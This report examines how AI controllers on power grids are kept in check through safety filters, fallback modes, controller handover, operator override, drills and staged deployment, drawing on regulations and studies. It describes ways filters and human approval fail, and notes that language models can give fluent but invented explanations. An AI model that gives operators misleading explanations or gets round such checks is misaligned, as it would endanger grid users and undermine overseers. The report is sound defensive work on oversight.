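The last protection is an automatic return to a simpler, proven fallback mode. Possible triggers include a failed input check, several refused commands in a row, and ten seconds without a command. Dispatch can switch from the model to a conventional solver, and battery control can switch to a fixed rule that responds to frequency. The fallback won't always perform better, as NESO's older forecasting tools showed in June 2026.

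### How a safety filter decides

A safety filter is software between the AI and the equipment that passes each command on, changes it or refuses it. A typical filter works like this:

1. Check the measurements. If any are missing, old or impossible, switch to the fallback.
2. Check that the AI has permission to give this command to this equipment. If not, refuse it.
3. Work out the range that the limits on size and rate of change allow.
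4. Simulate the command on the grid model, including the loss of any single major component. If it stays within every limit, send it.
5. Otherwise, look for the nearest command that does, and send that one.
6. If there is none, refuse the command and switch to the fallback.

Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, simulated a 2.5 MW battery that stores 10 MWh. Their limits keep its charge between 2% and 98% and let its output change by at most 0.5 MW from one hour to the next. Suppose a battery like this holds 3 MWh, is discharging at 1 MW and shares a 6 MW line with a solar farm. The rate limit allows 0.5 to 1.5 MW in the next hour. The stored energy would allow more than that, so it doesn't matter yet. The line has room for 6 MW minus the solar output:

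| Solar output | Allowed battery output | AI's command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 MW | 0.5 to 1.3 MW | 1.2 MW | Accepted |
| 4.7 MW | 0.5 to 1.3 MW | 2.0 MW | Reduced to 1.3 MW |
| 5.8 MW | None, because the line has room for only 0.2 MW | 1.2 MW | Refused |

In the last case, the filter can't satisfy both the line limit and the rate limit. Holding the battery at its present output would be a poor fallback, because the line would carry 6.8 MW. The fallback controller must be able to exceed the rate limit and cut the battery's output to 0.2 MW at once. Engineers have to decide in advance which limits the controller may exceed.

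*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that steps in only when a command would take the system out of its safe set. This set contains every state from which the system can stay within its limits indefinitely. Staying in the safe set is a much stronger condition than passing a check of the next five minutes, but the set is very hard to calculate for a large grid, so practical filters tend to check only a short way ahead.

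### What filters prevent and what they cost

Training alone doesn't reliably keep a controller within its limits. *PowerZooJax* (2026) is a set of simulated grid tasks. In one, a system operator must schedule power plants without ever breaking a limit. Every method tested overloaded some lines. As one learned controller's costs fell during training, its overloads and reserve shortfalls became more frequent. A version with penalties for violations avoided the shortfalls and reduced the overloads, but it cost more than a simple rule that uses the cheapest plants first.

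Chen and colleagues tested the same trained battery controllers with and without the limits, using New York market data from spring 2020. Without the limits, over a third of the hourly commands were infeasible, and the battery broke its rate limit about 23 times in 6,720 simulated hours. With the limits on, it never broke its rate limit, and profit rose from $13.00 to $16.45 per two weeks, perhaps because the controllers had been trained with the limits and had not learned to operate without them. A conventional optimiser with the same forecasts earned $22.94.

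Filters can also be expensive. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) required batteries to keep enough charge for a local grid to run on its own if it lost its connection to the main grid. This reserve adds to costs even on days when the connection holds and it isn't needed. With the full filter, the charge was practically never too low. An ordinary learned controller cost 7% less per day but often left the grid less protected, with a worst shortfall of 0.67 on the study's scale. Removing the safeguard from the filtered controller saved only 1% and left a worst shortfall of 0.40.

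Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter that simulates each switching action one step ahead. If a line would be loaded above 98%, the filter vetoes the action and does nothing instead. These are the results on a small grid after a forced line outage:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
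|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level design, with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival time, but lines still overloaded, probably because doing nothing isn't safe when a line is already out. The two-level design, in which the learned part chooses from a short list of switching actions, rarely needed a veto. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps and the filter brought no clear gain. The paper is a rough draft that has a placeholder where its charts should be and reports conflicting numbers of test runs, so its results are only suggestive.

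*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) reports a more thorough test. Its controllers move power between the three phases of a simulated 123-bus local network to keep them balanced. A learned classifier checks each set of commands, and when it predicts a violation, a second learned policy supplies replacements. Over eight test days, with new commands every three minutes, voltages went outside their limits in 0.05% of cases (about two in 3,840), by at most 0.4% of the nominal voltage.

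The system scored 0.957 for performance, compared with 0.929 to 0.935 for four other learning methods and 0.989 for a conventional optimal power flow. Checking and correcting the commands raised the calculation time from 6 to 11 milliseconds, while the conventional solver needed 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day. But the system differs in several ways from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. The classifier is also learned, so distribution shift could affect it too.

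Fast filters do not need a learned classifier. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) reduces a filter for frequency control to a single formula, so the filter does not have to solve an optimisation problem in real time. On a nine-bus system, the paper's learned controller cost less to run than a conventional robust design with the same safety guarantee.

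### When the filter's own information is wrong

A filter's guarantee holds only if its grid model and measurements are accurate enough. In the battery example, suppose the solar meter shows 4.7 MW when the farm is producing 5.0 MW. The filter would reduce the 2 MW command to 1.3 MW, and the line would carry 6.3 MW. A safety margin of 0.3 MW would prevent this overload, but it would leave line capacity unused whenever the meter was right.

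Models of local grids often contain errors. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) attributes them to inaccurate records, ageing equipment and imperfect knowledge of the lines. The study represents them as random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, so about one value in 22 is off by more than 10%.

An inaccurate model can also make control too cautious. In a test in *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025), the highest voltage without any control was 12.77 kV. A calculation based on an inaccurate model lowered it to 12.39 kV, further than necessary. A method that kept adjusting its commands as the grid responded settled at 12.59 kV, within the limit. Another such method temporarily exceeded the limit, reaching 12.68 kV.

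Engineers can design the filter to account for uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems* (Nguyen and Choi, 2023) describes a filter that changes the AI's commands as little as possible while keeping the network within its limits with a stated probability. The choice of probability matters because a 99% guarantee for each decision still allows almost three violations a day on average if the controller acts every five minutes.

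*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) estimates how far grid frequency could stray under a practical filter. The paper's ideal filter would need a central computer and a grid model, while the practical version uses only frequency estimates at each inverter, the device that connects a battery or solar farm to the grid. The paper calculates how much estimation errors, the filter's delay and changing demand could make the two filters differ. An operator could use a result like this to set the safety margin.

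Filters also do not enforce limits that their designers left out. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a filter that prevented every violation of the limits it covered in six simulated control tasks, none of them on a power grid. The controllers still broke speed and angle limits that the filter did not cover, while controllers trained with penalties on every limit did not break them. A grid filter that checks line loading but not voltage could likewise allow voltage violations.

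A filter that uses the same false data as the AI will approve the AI's mistake, so it should get at least one important measurement from its own source, such as a separate meter on the line it protects.

### Handing over smoothly

Switching off an AI can disturb the grid. Suppose an AI runs a fleet of batteries supplying 600 MW, and every battery's output drops to zero when the AI stops. The grid loses 600 MW at once, as if a power station had tripped.

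To avoid such a jolt, the backup has to be ready before the AI fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup controller that continuously calculates a safe response, even while another controller is in charge. Its first command should also match the present output. Many conventional controllers use the rule

output = K × error + I

where the error is the distance from the target, K is a fixed number and I is a correction built up from past errors. At the moment of transfer, software can set I to the present output minus K × error. If a battery is producing 40 MW and K × error is 25 MW, I starts at 15 MW and the output doesn't jump. The controller then moves towards its own target at a limited rate, which gives reserves time to respond.

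A slow transfer does not help if the AI's current output is already dangerous, so the switch must happen early enough for the backup to restore safe operation. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) worked out when to switch controllers in a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run on its own. Every 3.2 milliseconds, their software predicts a safety score for the next step and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, or the system is too close to its operating bounds, control passes to a conventional droop controller, which adjusts output in proportion to the deviation it measures.

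Damare and colleagues tested the switch to the droop controller using a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the droop controller took over about three steps, or 10 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. Falling back reduces performance somewhat. In one setup, the droop controller took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the neural controller.

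Handing control back needs rules too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the backup stays in control for good. An early return could make the system flip back and forth between controllers. Damare and colleagues therefore require

h ≥ m × η × |rate of change of h|

where η is the length of a step and m is the number of steps for which the system should stay safe. If h is 0.05 and changing by 2 per second, ten steps of 3.2 milliseconds would require 0.064, so the droop controller stays in charge. The system must also be well inside its operating bounds. On a transmission grid, a fault such as a corrupted data feed could persist after the readings look normal again, which is a good reason to let a person decide when the AI returns.

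### What CISA and Ofgem ask for

CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for when to switch, such as when the AI's output falls below performance or safety standards. The AI should fail without disrupting critical operations. Adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, so operators should include these in their safety and incident procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI.

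CISA also advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays in the AI's response. This is sensible for most tasks, but it doesn't help much in a voltage emergency, where a person would be even slower than the AI. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or other sensors to trigger human intervention.

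Ofgem treats AI as one part of a larger system and expects the rest of that system to provide much of the reliability. For AI that controls equipment such as batteries, Ofgem suggests using functional safety, the engineering practice of ensuring that protective systems work when something goes wrong. This may include "wraparound systems and guardrails" that keep the system in a safe state. Ofgem also warns that inappropriate shutdowns could cascade, and asks companies to plan how to recover from an AI failure.

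A company can examine a small filter and a simple fallback far more thoroughly than a large neural network. But neither CISA nor Ofgem sets a minimum accuracy for the filter's grid model, so a company could install a filter that looks adequate but protects very little.

### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

North American grids already have binding rules for one kind of automatic control, the remedial action scheme, which detects a particular disturbance and responds at once. For example, if a line from a hydropower region trips, the scheme might disconnect a generator to keep the remaining lines from overloading.

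Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) described three of the original standards for these schemes as "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable. FERC also objected that they gave responsibilities to the wrong regional bodies. It approved a replacement, PRC-012-2, in *Order No. 837* (2017). AI guidance that leaves the important details to each company could run into the same problem.

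PRC-012-2 requires the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, to review a scheme before a company puts it into service or changes how it functions. The coordinator normally has four months to respond, and the company must resolve any reliability problems the review finds before going ahead.

NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) also requires that the grid still meet its performance requirements if a single component of the scheme fails when it is needed, and that it stay stable if a malfunction triggers the scheme by mistake. "Limited impact" schemes are exempt because they can't cause or contribute to cascading failures or instability, even if they operate wrongly or not at all. A second copy of an AI model would cover a broken server, but covering a wrong decision calls for a backup based on a different method.

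Each scheme then needs a new evaluation at least every five years. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), an early draft of the standard, explains that changes to the grid can make a scheme less effective or alter its side effects. Texas RE (2025) lists 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first evaluations, more than eight years after FERC approved the standard. A learned controller on a fast-changing grid would need much more frequent checks.

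PRC-012-2 also applies to incorrect operations, which previously had a separate standard (FERC, 2017). When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owner normally has 120 days to take part in an analysis. The analysis covers whether the scheme responded to the right event, whether it worked as designed and whether it had any harmful effects. The owner must then prepare and carry out a plan to correct any fault found.

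These rules wouldn't fit every AI controller. NERC's definition covers schemes that detect predetermined conditions, while a learned controller may respond to a pattern that nobody specified in advance. Changes to a scheme's logic, other than corrections of errors, also require a new review. If retraining counted, a model retrained monthly could be awaiting approval most of the time. A workable alternative would be to review the filter, its limits and the fallback as strictly as a remedial action scheme, and let the company retrain the model within those limits without a new review. The limits would have to be tight enough that no command from the model could start a cascading failure, which is close to NERC's test for a limited impact scheme.

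## When and how operators can override AI

Filters and fallback modes protect the grid mainly against dangers that engineers anticipated. Operators in the control room may notice other dangers, such as a storm that arrives early or a repair crew still working on a line. To act on them, operators must be able to override the AI, which means rejecting its recommendation or stopping or reversing its action.

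### What an override requires

Suppose an AI recommends shifting 300 MW of generation from the north of a grid to the south, and the engineer on duty thinks this will overload a line. The engineer needs the authority to refuse without first calling a manager. Checking the recommendation takes time, skill, and information that doesn't come from the AI, such as the line's present loading and the age of the last reading. The engineer also needs another way to dispatch the plants. If the company retired its old dispatch software two years ago, refusing the AI's plan means working out a new one by hand.

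An override can also come too late to help. If a gas plant needs eight hours' notice and demand peaks at 6 pm, an operator who disagrees with the AI's decision to leave the plant off has to override it by 10 am. Reconnecting customers doesn't undo the outage they have already had. The operator's screen should therefore show the latest time an override would still work, which may be hours before any sign of trouble.

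### Which decisions leave time for approval

A person can approve an action in time only if they can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before harm occurs. For a sudden loss of generation, the formula for the initial rate of frequency change, f₀ × ΔP / (2E), gives a rough limit on the time available. If a 50 Hz grid (f₀) whose rotors store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy (E) loses 1,000 MW of generation (ΔP), frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 150), or about 0.17 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it drops by 0.8 Hz in about five seconds, while an operator would still be reading the first alarm.

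Operators might have time to check any one instruction, but there are too many to check them all. NESO's control room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. If each check took a minute, checking every action would occupy nearly five engineers at all times.

These two limits lead to three forms of human control:

| Form of control | Where it works | Examples |
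|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | There are minutes or hours to decide, and few enough actions to check | Unit commitment, planned switching, maintenance outages |
| A person supervises and can step in | Actions are frequent, but a single bad one does limited harm | Routine dispatch, battery instructions |
| People authorise the response in advance | Harm can occur within seconds | Frequency response, emergency voltage control |

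Effective supervision depends on how far an AI's error can grow before the operator reacts. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Suppose an AI starts changing battery output in the wrong direction, and an operator needs five minutes to notice and stop it. If the grid has 600 MW of reserve to cover such an error, the AI must not be able to change total battery output by more than 600 / 5 = 120 MW a minute. A slower operator or a smaller reserve would require a tighter limit.

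Software can also send routine instructions automatically and hold unusual ones for approval. A 20 MW change to a battery might go straight through, while a 500 MW change would wait for an engineer. If the engineer doesn't answer, the company should normally let the request lapse and keep the grid on a plan that someone has already checked, because treating silence as consent would remove the safeguard at the busiest moments.

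For the fastest actions, people decide beforehand what triggers the controller, how much power it may move and when it must stop. Operators can override the controller by disarming it, for example while technicians repair one of its sensors. But they need to do this before a disturbance and know what will protect the grid while it is disarmed.

### What NERC and Article 14 ask for

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations states that the operator should have the final input. This works when AI advises on the next day's schedule, but in a frequency emergency, the operator's final input has to be the settings and limits agreed beforehand.

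The white paper also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A related danger is that an operator who has seen hundreds of good recommendations may click "accept" out of habit, without checking the next one. The operator would still formally have the final say, but this would no longer protect against bad recommendations.

In the EU, human oversight is a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the AI Act's oversight rules, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

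- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It therefore doesn't require a person to approve every action. A fast voltage controller could comply if people set its limits, monitored it and could disarm it. The rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification.

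The requirement on automation bias is fairly weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, which a company could try to do with a training slide. Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, especially when someone has 30 seconds to decide. The requirement for a safe state is more useful in practice, because it would rule out a stop button that cut a large battery fleet's output to zero at once.

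Article 14 does not cover the many forecasting and advisory tools outside the high-risk class, although operators can find it just as hard to reject a bad forecast from these tools.

### The 2003 blackout

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. It began in the Ohio control area of the utility FirstEnergy. No AI was involved, but the blackout is a clear case of operators losing track of their grid because their software failed without any alert.

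According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, so the screens still worked, but no new alarms appeared. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs, including the still-stalled alarm software, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later.

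There were several signs of the failure. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59. Pens on paper charts drew flat lines because they kept repeating the last valid reading, and there is no indication that anyone noticed. A neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed this as wrong or irrelevant. The servers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, but they didn't check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen. They first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42.

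By then FirstEnergy had lost three 345-kilovolt lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three had touched overgrown trees while loaded at or below their emergency ratings, the first at only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The loss of a fourth major line, shortly before 16:06, set off the uncontrolled cascade.

The fourth line failed nearly two hours after the alarms did and an hour after the first line. The operators had far more time than in a frequency emergency, but they didn't know they had a decision to make. The rules at the time allowed 30 minutes to readjust the grid after losing a component. Even an operator who knew about the first line and took the full 30 minutes would have been too late for the second, which failed 26 minutes after the first.

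The Midwest ISO (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, should have provided a second opinion, but its state estimator lacked live data from one important line, which kept it from seeing FirstEnergy's trouble sooner. MISO received signals that breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each signal belonged to, and they missed the signals. Around 15:00 its software listed several hundred possible violations, far too many to sort through quickly.

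NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the failure of the alarm processor. The Task Force's findings support this. FirstEnergy had no procedure to keep operators informed about the state of their monitoring tools and no backup tools for seeing the grid, and its operators lacked adequate emergency training. The Cleveland-Akron area also lacked an adequate automatic scheme for disconnecting customers when voltage fell, so no action authorised in advance could make up for the operators' lack of awareness.

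An AI that filters alarms could fail in a way that is even harder to notice. If it hides important alarms but keeps showing minor ones, the screen will look as it does on a quiet day. FirstEnergy's alarm system could have been set up to report its own failure, but it wasn't. An AI tool should at least show when it last received data and last completed a calculation. Engineers can also send it a test event every few minutes and sound a separate alarm if the expected warning doesn't appear. Whoever restarts the software should phone the control room to confirm that it works there.

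### Why people accept bad advice

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces research on automation and attention back to a 1983 paper, *Ironies of automation*, and concludes that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what the machine misses. This is partly because people get less practice. If software handles all the easy cases, people step in only for the hardest ones, with less recent experience to draw on.

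Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the software doesn't flag. The second error is harder to guard against because there is no recommendation to question. Suppose a tool misses 50 out of 1,000 dangerous situations. If an operator checks everything independently and misses 10% of those 50, 5 go unnoticed. If the operator relies on the tool and misses 80% of them, 40 go unnoticed.

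The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A control room screen that accepts a plan with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it would similarly discourage operators from rejecting bad plans.

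Such results may not fully apply to experienced grid operators. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine user studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the other studies that tested experts this way found much weaker evidence of the bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. Grid operators do have an incentive, but they may be tired and busy with several problems at once.

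People can also trust AI too little. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice even after seeing evidence that the algorithm outperforms them. Training that only teaches operators to distrust AI could therefore make their decisions worse.

### What studies with grid operators have found

The few studies set in grid control rooms are small. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested an early prototype called ACAT, a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and other violations if a component fails. The only participant was a research engineer with control room experience. He solved simulated problems with and without ACAT's advice, in trials of about ten minutes, while wearing a heart monitor to measure mental load.

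He often ignored ACAT's advice. He was slightly faster without it, though the difference was not statistically significant, and his mental load rose slightly earlier in the trials with ACAT. He trusted the operations manual and his own expertise more than ACAT. Some of his reasons were practical. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and its recommendations often differed from normal practice. One person's reaction to an early prototype is weak evidence about operators in general, but it does show that a person in charge of an AI doesn't automatically rely on it too much.

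In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues studied TenneT's GridOptions switching tool with all eight senior operators who use it. In the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding an overloaded line and a plan to relieve it. All eight finished, although some needed help, and their average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate.

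GridOptions shows several plans with evidence for and against each, so operators have to compare them rather than accept or reject a single answer. This design should reduce both overreliance and needless rejection, but the study didn't test that and included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues point out that a heavier workload or more stress could change the results.

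Neither study shows how often a grid operator would approve a dangerous recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to give participants some wrong advice without warning them. The EU-funded AI4REALNET project has made a start. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the project has developed tests of operators' trust and workload, along with software that simulates cyberattacks and failures.

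Operators have mixed expectations about handling AI errors. In a NERC survey, 53% of respondents agreed that they would know when AI was giving them a bad answer, and 28% agreed that they would not know what to do if it failed. The first figure measures confidence rather than skill. FirstEnergy's operators would probably also have expected to notice a loss of alarms. The second figure is more worrying, because people have little reason to understate their readiness. A company could reduce that figure fairly quickly by writing a clear procedure and practising it.

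### Making refusal practical

Operators can judge advice better if they can see how uncertain it is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says that GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability before people can trust it to the right degree. A single figure such as "87% confident" doesn't help much, because it leaves out what might go wrong. It would be more useful to know that a plan keeps every line within its limit in 92 of 100 simulated cases and that the other eight all involve wind output above 3 GW, because the operator could then check whether output is likely to go that high.

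Participants in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) also said that engineers need to see an AI's rationale and confidence level, and must have the authority and skill to challenge it. They were discussing AI that organises equipment records, but the same needs arise in a control room. Their findings are not Ofgem policy.

An AI's reasons for a recommendation are most useful when the operator can check them independently. "Lower plant A by 80 MW because line 12 would reach 108% if line 9 failed" gives the operator two lines to check, which a general explanation of how the model works does not. Fluent explanations can mislead, particularly those from language models, which can invent convincing reasons. CISA says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology, and considers it an open question whether current explanation techniques are good enough for such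 equipment.

Companies can undermine an operator's authority to refuse without formally taking it away. If an engineer rejects a cheap plan for one that costs £40,000 more, the next day's accounts show the extra cost but not the overload that the refusal prevented. NESO's skip rate, which counts how often its control room passes over a cheaper option, is a sensible way to find waste. But holding individual engineers to a strict skip-rate target could push them to accept instructions they have good reason to doubt. A written promise not to discipline anyone for refusing in good faith would help, as would reviewing some accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones.

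Authority must also be clear between organisations. In 2003 FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO formal authority over it. The Task Force concluded that MISO should still have told FirstEnergy to make the grid safe. With AI, a battery company's software and the system operator could give conflicting instructions, so the contract should specify which one the battery follows.

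Too many warnings can leave an operator without time to check any of them properly. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 situations a day, five of them dangerous. If it catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, it produces about 105 alarms, 100 of them false. Checking them all at three minutes each takes more than five hours. CISA therefore advises companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If the alarms take longer to check than the shift allows, the company has to improve the detector, add staff or limit the tool to the most serious cases.

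### Training and drills without AI

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails. It recommends clear procedures for stepping in and training on what to do when the AI's output is invalid. CIGRE adds that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. New staff may never have had that understanding. For example, an engineer who joins in 2030 may never have scheduled plants without AI. Participants in Ofgem's lab likewise raised the problem of keeping knowledge that only experienced staff hold.

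The simplest drill is to switch the AI off in a simulator and have the team run the grid without it. This tests their manual skills and whether the alternative works, but not whether they would notice an AI error, because everyone knows the AI is off. Other drills should leave it running and make it fail in believable ways. The instructor might freeze its data while the clock on the screen keeps moving, hide one important alarm, or have it recommend a plan that relies on a line already out of service.

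Operators need simulators because accurate AI gives them little practice at catching mistakes. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 20 per shift, the operator will see one error about every 50 shifts and may not recognise it. A simulator drill can include three errors in an afternoon. It should also include correct recommendations that look strange, or the team will learn to reject anything unfamiliar.

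The results should show how long operators take to notice a problem, how much bad advice they accept and how much good advice they refuse. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) propose further measures for grid work. One adds up how far equipment is outside its operating limits, and another counts the changes an operator makes to correct this. Together they can distinguish a response that fixes the problem with few changes from one that fixes it with many disruptive changes.

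Drills take experienced people away from their desks, which strains a control room that is already short of staff. A company that can't spare people for regular drills should probably leave the AI in an advisory role, where operators keep using the old way of working.

### When approval is only a formality

Some critics think human oversight gets too much credit. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about AI once a person is watching. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* goes further, arguing that a person who defers to a flawed system can amplify its errors.

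Whether human approval helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 990 are right. The operator catches six of the ten bad ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones, or about 20. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the operator makes things worse. Approval helps only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (20 / 6). A switching action that could black out a city easily meets that threshold, but a 5 MW change to one battery probably doesn't, and the operator's time is better spent on other work.

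The calculation also assumes that the operator actually checks what the AI proposes. An operator who approves everything catches no errors, and may do harm by delaying urgent actions and giving managers a reason to relax other safeguards.

Approval times are better evidence of whether operators check the AI's advice than approval rates are. A high approval rate doesn't prove that operators have stopped checking, because they should accept most advice from an AI that is right 99% of the time. But if a proper check takes two minutes and most approvals take five seconds, few operators are checking properly. Drills with planted errors test this more directly.

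CISA argues that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained for emergencies. That is a good reason to ask operators for approval even where the AI is usually better, but only if they have to think before they answer. In a small share of cases each shift, a company could ask them to choose between two plans, or to estimate a line's loading before they see the AI's figure. Where that isn't possible, it is better to replace the approval step with strict limits that people set in advance than to have operators approve everything without thinking.

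## Testing before use and increasing autonomy in stages

Operators can supervise an AI tool properly only if someone has already found out where it fails. The usual approach is to give the tool more responsibility in steps, with a test before each one. The UK government lists staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility among the key considerations for AI in critical roles. It doesn't explain how to carry them out, and in its September 2026 call for evidence it asks the industry how to "stage autonomy safely".

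NESO's control room staff schedule generating units from a day ahead to four hours ahead through a mostly manual process of 47 steps, according to NESO's *NIA Project Registration and PEA Document*. The Advanced Scheduling Adviser, part of the Volta programme, is a research project to find out whether AI could recommend and test schedules for them. NESO's *Volta* lists the project as live, at a cost of £1 million, with dates from May 2025 to February 2026. That status doesn't mean that engineers rely on the tool. In September 2026 the UK government wrote that some of NESO's AI tools were already useful in operation and others were still in development, but it didn't say which group the adviser was in.

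A tool like the adviser could go through these stages. The sequence is a suggestion, not a legal requirement:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs off | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is needed | A measured problem that simpler software doesn't solve | Head of the control room | A conventional method does as well |
| Consequence analysis | A worst case, a safeguard and a named owner for each kind of failure | Risk manager from outside the project | Nobody can explain what happens when the tool is wrong |
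| Tests on past data | Better schedules than today's, including on the worst days | Independent testers | The gain disappears on later, unseen periods |
| Simulation | Secure schedules in emergencies that the developers haven't seen | Network security engineers | Any unexplained breach of a network limit |
| Shadow running | A year of live data, with every serious disagreement examined | Control room and IT managers | Late output, stale data or insecure schedules |
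| Advice to operators | Engineers schedule better with the tool and catch its errors | Head of the control room | Engineers approve bad advice or ignore the tool |
| Limited active control | A clean record long enough for the harm one error could do | Executive accountable for grid security | Any action outside the agreed limits |

The developer shouldn't sign off its own work at any stage, even if it is an outside partner. NESO's *The Volta programme* names Tapestry as one such partner. Tapestry is an energy project at X, the innovation lab of Google's parent company Alphabet.

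### Deciding whether to start

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-step method from Idaho National Laboratory for grid companies that are considering AI. The method is also available as a web tool, which the laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* describes as suitable for grid operators of every size. Companies begin by stating a specific problem that testers can measure, such as "outage scheduling takes six hours of manual analysis against a target of two" rather than "scheduling is slow".

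Companies then rate how mature the existing process is, and the rating determines whether AI should repair, improve or extend it. All three options assume that the company will use AI, so it should add its own comparison with conventional software. For the scheduling adviser, the obvious alternatives are ordinary code that automates some of the 47 steps and an optimisation program like the one in NESO's Open Balancing Platform.

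Jones and colleagues describe a large utility whose executives told staff to use AI to optimise planned outages at power plants. Plant managers, engineers and the finance department each understood this differently. Before writing any code, the team also found that its data was scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that company agreements did not allow its planned ChatGPT-based design. It fixed both problems and finished its proof of concept on schedule. The utility is unnamed and the account comes from people who promote the method, so this success is weak evidence that the method works in general. But the two problems are common and take little effort to look for.

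The consequence analysis considers what happens if the advisory tool is unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. If it is unavailable, engineers have to return to the manual process, which they can do only if they still know how. An inaccurate schedule might leave a plant off when it is needed for the evening peak. Even an accurate schedule is useless if it arrives after the plant's deadline for starting.

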